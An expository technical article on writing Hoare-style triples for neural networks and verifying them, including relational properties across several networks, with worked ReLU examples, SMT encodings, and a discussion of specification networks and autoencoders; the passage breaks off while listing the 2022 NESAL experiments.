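# Hoare-style specifications for neural networks and the verification of relations between networks

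## Hoare triples, and what changes when the program is a neural network

A Hoare triple, written {P} C {Q}, means that if the precondition P holds before the program C runs, and C terminates, then the postcondition Q holds afterwards. Computer scientists have used triples since 1969 to specify what programs should do and prove that they do it. More recently, researchers have used the same form for neural networks, where it means that for every input that satisfies P, the network's output satisfies Q. The form can also describe several networks at once, for instance to specify that a compressed network's output always stays close to the original's.

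"Hoare logic" can mean the notation alone or the notation together with a system of rules for proving triples. Most "Hoare-style" languages for neural networks have only the notation. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, writes his specifications as triples and does not define the rules, though he remarks that many of them appear implicitly. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, follow his notation and describe their language as inspired by Hoare logic. To prove a triple, both works translate the whole of it into one logical formula and give that formula to a separate program, a constraint solver.

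### Checking a triple by hand

Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, wrote P{Q}R, where Q is the program; the usual notation is now {P} Q {R}. Turing had already attached assertions to points in a factorial routine in 1949, and Floyd did the same for flowcharts in 1967 (Apt and Olderog, 2019, *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*). Hoare applied the method to ordinary program text and gave an axiom or rule for each construct of a small language, so that a proof follows the structure of the program.

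His axiom for assignment is

{P[x := t]} x := t {P}

where P[x := t] is the condition P with the expression t in place of x. The axiom runs backwards. Whatever is to be true of x after the assignment must already be true of t before it.

Hoare's example is a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction, with all variables ranging over the nonnegative integers:

```
r := x; q := 0;
while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := 1 + q)
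```

When the program ends, q should be the quotient and r the remainder, which means x = r + y·q and r < y. We can check that the equation holds when the loop begins by working backwards through the two opening assignments. Substituting 0 for q gives x = r + y·0, and then substituting x for r gives x = x + y·0. This is true for all x and y, so these assignments need no precondition.

The same substitution method works for the loop body. Replacing q with 1 + q, and then r with r − y, turns the equation into x = (r − y) + y·(1 + q), which simplifies back to x = r + y·q. So if the equation holds before a pass through the loop, it also holds afterward, which makes it a loop invariant. The loop stops only when y ≤ r is false, so r < y when it stops.

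The substitutions are mechanical, but somebody has to think of the invariant, and Apt and Olderog describe finding it as essential for the proof to succeed.

The triple is true even if y = 0 and the program subtracts zero forever, because it describes the result only "provided that the program successfully terminates", in Hoare's words. This is called partial correctness. Total correctness also requires that the program stop, which we can prove here with a further argument that assumes y > 0 and shows that r shrinks on every pass.

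### A network as a program

A ReLU network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and usually then applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to every entry. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a small one that computes the larger of two numbers:

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms together equal x₂, and the first adds the difference whenever x₁ is larger.

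Such a network can be read as a program that computes one variable per neuron, in any order that puts each neuron after its inputs. Each ReLU is then an if-then-else statement, "if z ≥ 0 then return z, else return 0", as *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (2025) describes. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) translated a class of networks into imperative programs and analysed selected paths through them, such as the path that a particular training image takes.

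Neural networks have no loops, so a proof about them needs no loop invariants, and finding the invariant was the hardest step of Hoare's division proof. They always terminate, so partial and total correctness coincide. Recurrent networks, which process sequences, do have a loop in their diagrams, but the length of the input fixes how many times it runs. Albarghouthi therefore treats them as loop-free programs too, one for each input length.

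The difficulty moves to the branches, because Hoare logic's rule for if-then-else requires a proof of each branch, and n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of branches. Bollig's small network has three ReLUs and so up to eight combinations, some of which are impossible because x₂ and −x₂ cannot both be positive. A network with thousands of ReLUs has far too many combinations to list, and working out which of them can occur is part of the problem.

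The other difficulty is knowing what to prove. A programmer who writes a division routine has a postcondition in mind, but nobody can read an intention off the weights that training produces. Bollig illustrates this by keeping the shape of the maximum network and changing the numbers in it. The altered network returns 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93), all close to the maximum but not equal to it. We cannot tell from the weights whether this is a faulty maximum function or a correct version of something else.

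For the tasks people train networks on, it is usually impossible to write the full postcondition. Albarghouthi calls proving functional correctness (that the program computes exactly the intended function) unrealistic for such tasks, because nobody can define recognising a cat mathematically. Xie and colleagues argue similarly that, for a car that must brake at stop signs, a postcondition on pixels would have to capture every position, shape and orientation of every stop sign, and anyone who could write that down could program the detector directly.

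Engineers can still specify parts of the desired behaviour, and sometimes they know enough to do this well. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise an aircraft how to avoid a collision. The designers of the collision avoidance software formulated nine properties for it. Albarghouthi writes one ACAS Xu property as a triple. Its precondition is that the intruding aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and flying slowly while one's own aircraft flies fast. Its postcondition is that the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500. (The network recommends the action with the lowest score.) Nine such properties are far from a full description of safe flying, and Albarghouthi is among those who think specification is harder than verification.

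### Local robustness as a triple

The most-studied property needs hardly any knowledge of the task. Local robustness requires that small changes to one particular input leave the classification alone. In Albarghouthi's example a network f takes a greyscale image, a vector of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns two numbers: r₁, the probability that the image shows a cat, and r₂, the probability that it shows a dog. Let c be an image that f correctly classifies as a cat. The triple is

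```
{ |x − c| ≤ 0.1 }
r ← f(x)
{ r₁ > r₂ }
```

The precondition allows x to be any image in which each pixel differs from the corresponding pixel in c by at most 0.1. There are infinitely many such images, so testing cannot establish the property. A counterexample is a single such image for which r₁ > r₂ fails.

This guarantee covers only images close to c, so a different photograph of the same cat needs its own triple and its own proof. The condition on pixels also only approximates what people mean by a small change. A slightly tilted copy of the photograph still obviously shows a cat, but many of its pixels can differ from the original by more than 0.1.

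### From triple to formula

To prove a triple like this automatically, a verifier translates it into linear real arithmetic, LRA for short. The atoms of LRA are linear equations and inequalities over real variables, which one may combine with "and", "or" and "not". An example is

(x + y ≤ 0 ∧ x − 2y < 10) ∨ x > 100

which x = 0, y = 0 makes true. A condition such as x·y ≤ 1 multiplies two variables and falls outside LRA.

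A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of numbers makes it true, and valid if every assignment does. For example, x < 10 is satisfiable but not valid, while x ≤ 5 ∨ x > 3 is valid. One can prove that a formula is valid by showing that its negation is unsatisfiable. The negation of x ≤ 5 ∨ x > 3 is x > 5 ∧ x ≤ 3, which no number satisfies, so the original is valid. Verifiers rely on this method because solvers are built to search for satisfying assignments.

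The solvers are SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers. In the basic method that Albarghouthi describes, the solver first removes the arithmetic by replacing each inequality with a letter. For example, x ≤ 0 ∧ x ≥ 10 becomes p ∧ q, and the solver finds that making both letters true satisfies the formula. A second component, which handles linear arithmetic, then checks whether any number is both at most 0 and at least 10. None is, so the solver excludes that combination of letters and looks for another. No other combination satisfies p ∧ q, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

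ReLU networks fit into LRA exactly. For a ReLU with input z and output v, the encoding is

(z > 0 ⇒ v = z) ∧ (z ≤ 0 ⇒ v = 0)

Joining one such piece per neuron with equations for the connections gives a formula F that is true of exactly those inputs and outputs that belong together. F grows only in proportion to the network; the exponential number of branches stays hidden in its implications. The triple then becomes the verification condition

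(P ∧ F) ⇒ Q

and the solver receives its negation, P ∧ F ∧ ¬Q. If that is unsatisfiable, the triple holds. If it is satisfiable, the satisfying assignment contains an input that breaks the triple.

Albarghouthi's smallest example shows the whole procedure. Let f(x) = x and consider

{ |x − 1| ≤ 0.1 }  r ← f(x)  { r ≥ 1 }

The precondition amounts to 0.9 ≤ x ≤ 1.1, the network to r = x, and the negated postcondition to r < 1. The value x = 0.99 satisfies all three, since f returns 0.99, so it is a counterexample and the triple is false. Hoare's assignment axiom leads to the same result. Substituting x for r in r ≥ 1 yields x ≥ 1, which the precondition does not guarantee. With the weaker postcondition r ≥ 0.9, the solver must find an x with 0.9 ≤ x ≤ 1.1 and x < 0.9. No such x exists, so the weaker triple is proved.

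ReLUs make real networks hard to verify. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) explains that linear constraints alone form a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time, but adding ReLU constraints makes the problem NP-complete. A solver can always split a ReLU into its two cases and treat each separately, but every split enlarges the search. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that postpones splitting. It lets a ReLU's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU constraint, repairs violations as it goes, and splits only where repair is not enough.

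Bounds can remove a case split. In the maximum network, if the precondition puts x₁ within 0.1 of 5 and x₂ within 0.1 of 2, then x₁ − x₂ is at least 2.8 and x₂ is at least 1.9. The first two ReLUs therefore pass their inputs through and the third returns 0, so the network computes x₁ everywhere in this region. Avoiding splits this way is a large part of why local properties, which cover small input regions, are easier to prove than properties of all inputs.

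### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it certifies every true one. Certifying a property by testing is unsound. For example, the triple for f(x) = x and r ≥ 1 is false, but it passes tests on the inputs 1, 1.05 and 1.1.

Incompleteness tends to come from approximation. Some networks use the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) in place of ReLU. It is not piecewise linear, so LRA cannot express it exactly, and Albarghouthi encloses the curve in boxes. For inputs above 1, his encoding allows any output between 0.73 and 1. Suppose we want to prove that σ(x) ≤ 0.9 for all x between 1 and 2. This is true, since σ(2) is about 0.88, but the verifier cannot prove it because the encoding also allows an output of 0.95. The verifier is still sound, because the boxes contain every output of the real function. With finer boxes it could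 prove this property, but it would still fail to prove some tighter true bounds.

Logicians also describe systems of proof rules as sound or complete. Hoare's rules are sound but incomplete. Apt and Olderog illustrate the incompleteness with {true} x := 0 {x ≠ 1}. The assignment axiom reduces this triple to the fact that 0 ≠ 1, but the rules for programs cannot prove facts about numbers. Adding rules for arithmetic does not solve the problem in general, because no proof system captures all truths of integer arithmetic. ReLU networks can avoid this problem because their conditions can stay within LRA, which is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can settle every formula in it.

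### One run or two

The cat triple concerns one run of the network at a time, so a single image x and its output f(x) are enough to tell whether that run violates it. Albarghouthi also writes robustness with two calls, r₁ ← f(x) and r₂ ← f(c), and requires the same class from both. This version still concerns one run at a time, because c is a fixed image and f(c) is a constant that can be computed beforehand.

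Monotonicity is different. A network that predicts house prices should not lower the price when the floor area grows and all else stays equal. With x and x′ standing for the floor area:

```
{ x > x′ }
r ← f(x)
r′ ← f(x′)
{ r ≥ r′ }
```

Suppose the network prices a house of 100 square metres at 300,000 and one of 110 square metres at 290,000. Neither prediction is clearly wrong by itself, but the pair violates the property. A relational property is a property of two or more executions taken together. Fairness, as Xie and colleagues define it, is also relational. It requires that two applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature such as sex receive the same output, so a counterexample is a pair of applicants. Robustness also becomes relational if c can vary along with x.

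Terms in the literature do not always follow this distinction. Cordeiro and colleagues use "hyper-properties" for guarantees that cover any input, rather than inputs near the data, and they list the closeness of two networks around a given input under "geometric properties". By the definition used here, that closeness is relational, because checking it requires running both networks.

Translating a relational triple into LRA requires no new logic. The formula contains one copy of the encoding for each run, with separate variables, and the copies can encode different networks. Each copy has its own branches, so two runs of a network with n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ combinations of branches, compared with up to 2ⁿ for one run.

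## Writing one specification over several networks

Albarghouthi gives a general form that covers all the triples shown so far, with any number ℓ of network calls between the two conditions:

```
{ P }
r₁ ← f₁(x₁)
r₂ ← f₂(x₂)
...
rₗ ← fₗ(xₗ)
{ Q }
```

Each xᵢ is an input vector and each rᵢ holds the output of one call. P is a condition on the inputs, while Q can also refer to the outputs. The triple holds if Q is true after the ℓ calls for every choice of inputs that satisfies P. A counterexample specifies all the inputs together. The cat triple has one call, and monotonicity has two calls to the same network. Comparing a compressed network with the original takes one call to each.

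The notation looks like a program that runs line by line, but the order of the lines makes no difference, because no call reads the output of another. Xie and colleagues join the calls with "and" instead in their language NESAL, the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language:

```
{ φpre(x₁, …, xₗ) }
y₁ ← h₁(x₁) ∧ … ∧ yₗ ← hₗ(xₗ)
{ φpost(x₁, …, xₗ, y₁, …, yₗ) }
```

The precondition φpre may refer only to the input vectors, and the postcondition φpost may refer to both inputs and outputs. Both conditions are quantifier-free, so they combine equations and inequalities with "and", "or" and "not" but contain no "for all" or "there exists". A single implicit "for all" in front of the whole triple covers every input.

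Each hᵢ in the middle is one of the networks f, g₁, …, gₖ. We want to verify f, so at least one call must be to f. The networks g₁, …, gₖ are specification networks, which are trained to represent concepts that logic cannot define directly, such as "this image shows a stop sign". Xie and colleagues use a single f only to simplify their presentation, and note that the language extends easily to several networks under verification. The roles of f and g don't affect whether a triple is true. If the two networks disagree, the triple fails, and we have to work out separately which one was wrong.

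Their main example has a driving network f, which turns a camera image into one of the commands "left", "right", "accelerate" and "decelerate", and a stop-sign detector g:

```
{ x₁ = x₂ }
y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)
{ y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate }
```

*A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) expresses the same content without assignments. Its Hoare triple is a statement "for all x, P(x) implies S(x)", where S may contain the network N as a function. Robustness around a fixed input v then has the postcondition |N(x) − N(v)| ≤ δ. An assignment y ← N(x) only names the value N(x), but such names are useful when we negate the postcondition for a solver.

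### Conditions that fit into linear arithmetic

The words "yes" and "decelerate" stand for conditions on numbers. If f outputs one score per command and the car follows the highest score, then "y₁ = decelerate" means that the score for "decelerate" is greater than each of the other three. This condition consists of three linear inequalities, which LRA can express.

Stating that two classifiers choose the same class takes a longer formula, and its length depends on how we treat ties. Bollig defines argmax as the set of all positions that share the highest score, so his formula for "same argmax" has one case for every set of classes, or 1,024 cases for a network that recognises the ten digits. Albarghouthi assumes that ties do not occur, so ten cases are enough, one for each digit that both networks could score highest.

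Distances must also be expressed in LRA. The condition |x| ≤ 5 becomes x ≤ 5 ∧ −x ≤ 5, so we can bound the largest difference in any coordinate with two inequalities per coordinate. For the Manhattan distance, which sums the absolute differences over all coordinates, Bollig adds a variable zᵢ for each coordinate, constrains it to equal the absolute difference there, and bounds the sum of the zᵢ. The Euclidean distance falls outside LRA because squaring the differences multiplies variables.

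### Calling one network several times

The number ℓ counts calls, and nothing in either language stops us from calling the same network more than once. Many relational properties depend on this. One example is global robustness, the property studied in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026). It is local robustness with both images free to vary. One way to write it is

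```
{ d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ε }
y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← f(x₂)
{ d(y₁, y₂) ≤ δ }
```

where d is a distance.

Some properties seem to need far more than two calls. Bollig describes a network that predicts a candidate's votes from the ages of a group of people. The order of the ages should not affect the prediction. His formula applies the network to every ordering of the inputs, so a group of five requires 120 copies of the network.

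We need only two copies if we put more into the precondition. Let x₂ be x₁ with two neighbouring entries swapped, and require that both inputs give the same output. Any reordering is a series of such swaps, so if a network passes this test for every x₁, its output doesn't depend on the order. For five people the precondition has four cases, one for each pair of neighbours. Fewer copies mean fewer branches to search, so this version should usually be much easier to prove.

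### Why the precondition has to tie the inputs together

In NESAL's general form each call has its own input vector, so x₁ and x₂ can take different values unless the precondition prevents it. Suppose we left out x₁ = x₂ in the stop-sign triple. A solver could then choose an image of a stop sign for g and an image of an empty motorway for f. The detector answers "yes", the car keeps its speed, and the triple fails even if both networks are perfect. (Xie and colleagues often write the same x in both calls, as Albarghouthi does. This is shorthand for separate inputs with an equation between them.)

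Stating the link as a condition also lets us use links other than equality. If f takes pixel values from 0 to 255 and g takes values from 0 to 1, the right precondition is the linear equation x₁ = 255·x₂. If g takes a smaller picture, we can require each of its pixels to be the average of a block of pixels in the larger one, which is also a linear condition.

In one of his equivalence triples, Albarghouthi links the inputs of the two networks more loosely. Given a finite set S of images, he takes an image x₁ from S and two variants, x₂ and x₃, each within 0.1 of x₁ in every pixel. The network f must assign x₂ the same class that g assigns x₃. Neither network takes x₁ as input, and its only role is to keep x₂ and x₃ close to a realistic image. A NESAL precondition contains only network inputs, so it could not include x₁, but because S is finite, we can write one case for each image in S instead.

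Sometimes we do want one network to read the output of another, for instance when a decoder reads what an encoder produced. The precondition cannot contain x₂ = y₁, because it may not mention outputs. The postcondition can:

```
{ true }
y₁ ← h₁(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← h₂(x₂)
{ x₂ = y₁ → Q }
```

For most pairs of inputs, x₂ differs from y₁ and the postcondition is trivially true. The triple can fail only when h₂ receives the output of h₁ as its input, so the triple holds if and only if the chained network satisfies Q.

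### From several networks to one formula

The translation starts with one network at a time. Xie and colleagues introduce a real variable X_v for the output of each neuron v. For a neuron with a ReLU they add a second variable Y_v for the value that enters the ReLU. The formula for that neuron is

```
Y_v = w₁·X_u₁ + … + w_m·X_u_m
∧ (Y_v ≤ 0 ⇒ X_v = 0)
∧ (Y_v > 0 ⇒ X_v = Y_v)
```

where u₁, …, u_m are the neurons that feed into v and w₁, …, w_m are the weights on those connections. The first line is the affine map, and the other two are the same ReLU encoding as before. Xie and colleagues leave out the bias, the constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum, because they can fold it into the activation function. In LRA we would simply add the constant to the first line.

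Joining these formulas with "and" gives the formula F for the network. Bollig builds his version layer by layer. If one formula relates the input x to the hidden values z, and another relates z to the output y, then "there exists a z for which both hold" relates x to y. NESAL has no quantifiers, so the hidden neurons remain ordinary variables, and the solver must find values for them as well as for the inputs.

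For a triple with ℓ calls we write one such formula per call and join them. The verification condition, which Xie and colleagues call ψ, is

(P ∧ F₁ ∧ … ∧ Fₗ) ⇒ Q

with the neuron variables in place of the inputs and outputs that P and Q mention.

Each call needs its own variables, even when two calls use the same network. Albarghouthi explicitly assumes that each graph in the triple has unique nodes. Suppose we reuse one input variable v for both calls in the monotonicity triple, whose precondition is x > x′. The formula then contains x = v, x′ = v and x > x′, which no numbers satisfy. The solver returns "unsatisfiable" whatever the network's weights are, and we conclude that the network is monotone. Xie and colleagues write their general case with one formula for each network, F_f ∧ F_g₁ ∧ …, so anyone who implements it must make a fresh copy of the formula when the triple calls a network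 twice.

### Why the translation is correct

The argument depends on a lemma about a single network. If the input variables are fixed to an input x, then F is true exactly when every variable X_v equals the output of neuron v on x. Xie and colleagues prove this by induction over the layers. If the variables of one layer have the right values, the formulas for the next layer allow only one value for each neuron there. The output variables must therefore equal f(x).

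The correctness theorem follows:

**A network f satisfies a triple if and only if ¬ψ is unsatisfiable, that is, if and only if ψ is valid. If some assignment satisfies ¬ψ, the values it gives to the input variables are an input on which f violates the triple.**

To prove it, we write ¬ψ as P ∧ F ∧ ¬Q. If an assignment satisfies this formula, its input values satisfy P, and by the lemma its output values are the ones that f computes. These outputs violate Q, so the input is a counterexample. Conversely, if some input x is a counterexample, we can satisfy ¬ψ by giving each neuron variable the value that the neuron produces on x, which makes P, F and ¬Q all true. With several networks, we apply the lemma to each copy separately, which works because the copies share no variables.

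Theorem 1 in the extended version of the NESAL paper has a misprint. It states that f satisfies the property if and only if ¬ψ "is satisfiable (i.e., ψ is valid)". But ψ is valid exactly when ¬ψ is unsatisfiable, so "satisfiable" should be "unsatisfiable". The sentence before the theorem also has ψ where the argument needs ¬ψ. The conference version by Xie and colleagues omits the theorem and refers readers to the extended version for the reduction, but its background section correctly states that if ¬ψ is unsatisfiable, then ψ is valid and the network has the property.

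The theorem does not depend on ReLU. The same proof works for sigmoid neurons, although LRA cannot express their formulas.

### A pair of networks worked through

Consider two small networks with one input each:

f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x)

g(x) = ReLU(1.9x) − ReLU(x)

We could think of g as a copy of f in which someone has rounded or retrained one weight. The claim is that they differ by at most 0.1 for inputs between −1 and 1:

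```
{ x₁ = x₂ ∧ −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 }
y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)
{ −0.1 ≤ y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0.1 }
```

The formula for f has variables a₁ and a₂ for the values that enter its ReLUs, and p₁ and p₂ for the values that come out:

```
a₁ = 2x₁ ∧ (a₁ ≤ 0 ⇒ p₁ = 0) ∧ (a₁ > 0 ⇒ p₁ = a₁)
∧ a₂ = x₁ ∧ (a₂ ≤ 0 ⇒ p₂ = 0) ∧ (a₂ > 0 ⇒ p₂ = a₂)
∧ y₁ = p₁ − p₂
```

The formula for g has the same form with fresh variables:

```
b₁ = 1.9x₂ ∧ (b₁ ≤ 0 ⇒ q₁ = 0) ∧ (b₁ > 0 ⇒ q₁ = b₁)
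∧ b₂ = x₂ ∧ (b₂ ≤ 0 ⇒ q₂ = 0) ∧ (b₂ > 0 ⇒ q₂ = b₂)
∧ y₂ = q₁ − q₂
```

The solver receives both of these together with the precondition and the negated postcondition, which is

y₁ − y₂ > 0.1 ∨ y₁ − y₂ < −0.1

Only two of the 16 combinations of branches for the four ReLUs can occur. Here x₁ and x₂ are the same number x, and all four ReLUs receive a positive multiple of x, so they are either all active or all inactive.

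If x ≤ 0, every ReLU returns 0. Then y₁ = y₂ = 0, and the difference is neither above 0.1 nor below −0.1.

If x > 0, every ReLU passes its input through. Then y₁ = 2x − x = x and y₂ = 1.9x − x = 0.9x, so the difference is 0.1x. It cannot exceed 0.1, because the precondition rules out x > 1, and it cannot be below −0.1, because x is positive.

Neither case has a solution, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the triple holds.

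Now replace 0.1 with 0.05 in the postcondition. The case x ≤ 0 still has no solution, but for x > 0 the negated postcondition now requires 0.1x > 0.05, or x > 0.5. Every x above 0.5 and up to 1 is a counterexample. At x = 1, for instance, a solver's assignment would contain a₁ = p₁ = 2, a₂ = p₂ = 1 and y₁ = 1 for f, and b₁ = q₁ = 1.9, b₂ = q₂ = 1 and y₂ = 0.9 for g. The outputs differ by 0.1, so the triple is false. This is also where the difference is largest, so 0.1 is the smallest bound that we can prove on this interval. (The proof uses exact arithmetic. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, the computed difference at x = 1 comes out very slightly above 0.1.)

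The equation x₁ = x₂ is essential here too. Without it, a solver could set x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, which give f(1) = 1 and g(−1) = 0. The two networks would seem to differ by 1, ten times the true maximum.

### Closeness over unbounded inputs

Suppose we drop the limits on x and require only that both networks receive the same input. In the shorthand with a single x, this is the precondition "true". The difference is still 0.1x for positive x, so no finite bound B holds, because the input x = 10B + 1 gives a difference of B + 0.1. This happens even though g is just f with one weight changed by 5 per cent.

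The same thing happens with most pairs of ReLU networks. A ReLU network with one input computes a continuous piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces. If R is large enough, two such functions are both on their last pieces to the right of R, where they equal ax + b and cx + d. Their difference there is (a − c)x + (b − d), which is bounded only if a = c. The first pieces, to the left of −R, must have equal slopes for the same reason. Between −R and R the difference is bounded because both functions are continuous. So the two functions stay within a finite distance of each other on the whole line if and only if their first pieces have equal slopes and their last pieces do too.

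With several inputs, the precondition may bound some and leave others unbounded. The slopes then have to agree only along the unbounded directions. For example, the functions u + v and v have different slopes in u, but if the precondition limits u to between 0 and 1 and leaves v free, the two functions never differ by more than 1.

If all inputs are unrestricted, we can compare the networks' slopes far from the origin by setting every bias in both networks to zero. Biases are fixed numbers, so they matter less as the inputs grow. The outputs of two ReLU networks stay within a finite distance of each other on all inputs exactly when the networks compute the same function with their biases set to zero. The functions ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1) pass this test, and they never differ by more than 1. Our f and g fail it because they have no biases and differ at x = 1.

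Retraining a network, rounding its weights or removing some of them will nearly always change the slopes. ε-equivalence (the outputs differ by at most ε on every allowed input) is therefore a sensible specification only when the precondition limits the inputs, for instance by keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Xie and colleagues test whether two networks, possibly of different architecture, agree up to ε under the precondition "true". Read literally, this precondition puts no limit on the pixel values, so the property is almost certainly false for two separately trained networks, however closely they agree on real images. The tool found a counterexample in every test of this property.

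### What a solver needs

A general-purpose SMT solver can handle several networks without modification because its input is a formula, which contains only variables and constraints. Nothing in the worked example marks p₁ as part of f or q₁ as part of g. Xie and colleagues list dReal, CVC4 and Z3 as solvers that work unmodified.

We can also see this by merging the two networks. If we place f and g side by side, feed both the same input and subtract their outputs in a final layer, we get a single network that computes f(x) − g(x). In the example, the two ReLU(x) terms cancel and leave ReLU(2x) − ReLU(1.9x). The relational property of f and g is then an ordinary property of one run of the merged network.

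Specialised solvers for neural networks, such as Planet, Reluplex and Marabou, accept a narrower class of formulas. They treat a ReLU as a built-in constraint, "X equals ReLU(Y)", and search for values that satisfy all these constraints and some linear ones. They are not built to handle the negation, "X does not equal ReLU(Y)". Xie and colleagues point out that this restriction causes no trouble. The solver receives P ∧ F₁ ∧ … ∧ Fₗ ∧ ¬Q, in which the negation applies only to Q, so every ReLU constraint appears un-negated. If Q contained the networks themselves, as in |N(x) − N(v)| ≤ δ, we would first have to move them out of Q and name their outputs. In NESAL the assignments have already done that.

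The standard version of Marabou, however, could not read a query with more than one network. Xie and colleagues therefore built the Neuro-Symbolic Verifier (NSV), a Python prototype on top of Marabou. They extended the input language to accept several networks and NESAL properties, and added a record of which variables and constraints belong to which network. They used that record to extend the reports, so that a counterexample can contain an input for each network. Without the record, a user would get a long list of numbers with no indication of which ones form the image for f and which form the image for g.

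None of this required substantial changes to Marabou's core. Its developers have since reworked the solver, and *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes support for more input formats and a more powerful Python interface. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) now provides a standard way to write such queries by allowing one query to declare several networks.

An unchanged solver core handles only variables and constraints, so it has no special method for exploiting the similarity between two nearly identical networks. In the example, it would have to derive that all four ReLUs switch together. For two large networks, it may have to search a great many combinations of branches that never occur. Xie and colleagues leave algorithms that reason about several interdependent networks to future work.

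## Trained networks as part of the specification

In the stop-sign triple, the driving network f must output "decelerate" whenever the detector g outputs "yes". The detector stands in for a condition that nobody can write as constraints on pixels. Once g is trained, its encoding and the condition that "yes" scores higher than "no" form an exact formula that a solver can use. How accurately this formula picks out images of stop signs depends on how well g has learned to recognise them.

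### What we have to believe about g

Let S(x) mean that image x shows a stop sign. We want to prove that S(x) implies f(x) = decelerate. The triple covers only images where g(x) = yes, so we also need to know that S(x) implies g(x) = yes, meaning that g never misses a stop sign. That premise contains S, which we still can't write in logic, so we have the same problem as before, but for a network with a much simpler job than driving.

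We can test the premise on labelled photographs. Suppose g detects 98 stop signs out of 100. If we prove the triple, we know that f brakes for those 98, but not whether it brakes for the other two. If g instead outputs "yes" for a red billboard and f drives on, the solver reports a counterexample even though f was right. A person who looks at the counterexample will notice the billboard, but nothing in the solver's result shows that g missed a stop sign.

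Adversarial inputs make both errors worse. A little noise on a picture of a stop sign may change g's output to "no", so the triple holds for that picture whatever f does. Noise on a picture of an empty road may change g's output to "yes". A solver readily finds such pictures because it searches all inputs for one where g outputs "yes" and f does not brake.

The two networks may also make the same mistake. If neither training set contained snow-covered signs, f and g may both miss them, and the triple would still hold for every such image.

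Xie and colleagues recommend training g on a different dataset from f, preferably with a different architecture and training settings. They also suggest creating public repositories of specification networks, and published their own networks to start one. Regulators, or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV, might one day supply reference networks.

Separate training data should help with errors that come from the data, such as wrong labels in one training set. It should help less with a sign half hidden behind a branch, which is hard for any detector. A reference network would give every manufacturer the same test, and somebody would be responsible for its quality. But the inspection body, like anyone else, could only test the network on images, and the network's misses would affect every manufacturer's test.

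If g is good enough to define a stop sign, the car could run g itself and brake whenever it outputs "yes", which would make the triple true without any proof. One reason not to do this is that g may be too large or slow to run on the road. But a large g is also a problem for the solver, which has to handle the encodings of both f and g. The method therefore works best when g is accurate enough to trust, small enough to encode and for some reason unsuitable for the car.

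### An autoencoder in place of the data distribution

NESAL also uses specification networks to restrict a property to realistic inputs. Most combinations of pixel values look like television static. A property that covers all inputs can fail on one of these, and that failure may not matter.

Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the inputs a network will receive in operation usually have no precise mathematical definition. The common substitute is a small region around each training input, but a training set can contain hundreds of millions of items, too many to write into a specification.

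Xie and colleagues use an autoencoder instead. This is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the input from them. It should reconstruct images like those in its training data well and other images badly. If g is an autoencoder and P is the property we want to check, the triple is

```
{ true }
y₁ ← f(x) ∧ y₂ ← g(x)
{ d(x, y₂) ≤ ε → P(x, y₁) }
```

The restriction is in the postcondition because a NESAL precondition cannot refer to outputs. Any counterexample violates P and is an input that g reconstructs to within ε.

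That second fact is weaker than it sounds. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that a linear autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct inputs arbitrarily far from its training data. Such a network learns a flat subspace close to the data and projects every input onto it. It returns any point already in the subspace unchanged, and the subspace extends infinitely far.

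They give a similar example with a ReLU, which we can illustrate with two-pixel images. Suppose both pixels are equal in every training image and their values cluster around 0.1 and 0.9. An autoencoder can compute h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and return (h/2, h/2). It reconstructs (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9) perfectly, but also (1000, 1000). Limiting the pixel values would exclude that input, but the autoencoder would still perfectly reconstruct (0.5, 0.5), which resembles neither cluster. Bouman and Heskes found both kinds of failure, beyond the data and between clusters, in experiments with nonlinear autoencoders.

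An autoencoder can also reject real data. For a real but slightly unusual image with the values (0.9, 0.7), our autoencoder returns (0.8, 0.8), which is off by 0.1 in each pixel. That exceeds ε = 0.05, so the triple holds for this image whatever f outputs. The proof leaves out real images when ε is too small, but making ε too large allows counterexamples that look like nothing in the data.

### The experiments of 2022

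Xie and colleagues tested three properties on MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits, and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which contains images of 43 types of traffic sign. They used the first ten GTSRB types as target classes. In each property, d is the largest difference in any coordinate, c is a class, and the precondition is "true".

P1 requires f to agree with a detector g that was trained for class c alone. It is a simpler version of the stop-sign property, with the postcondition

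y₂ = 1 → argmax(y₁) = c

P2 uses an autoencoder as g and requires high confidence on realistic inputs:

(d(x, y₂) ≤ ε ∧ argmax(y₁) = c) → conf > δ

Here conf is the score for c minus the sum of the other scores divided by the number of classes. If c scores 12 and each of the nine other digits scores 1, then conf = 12 − 9/10 = 11.1.

P3 requires two networks to compute the same outputs up to ε:

d(y₁, y₂) ≤ ε

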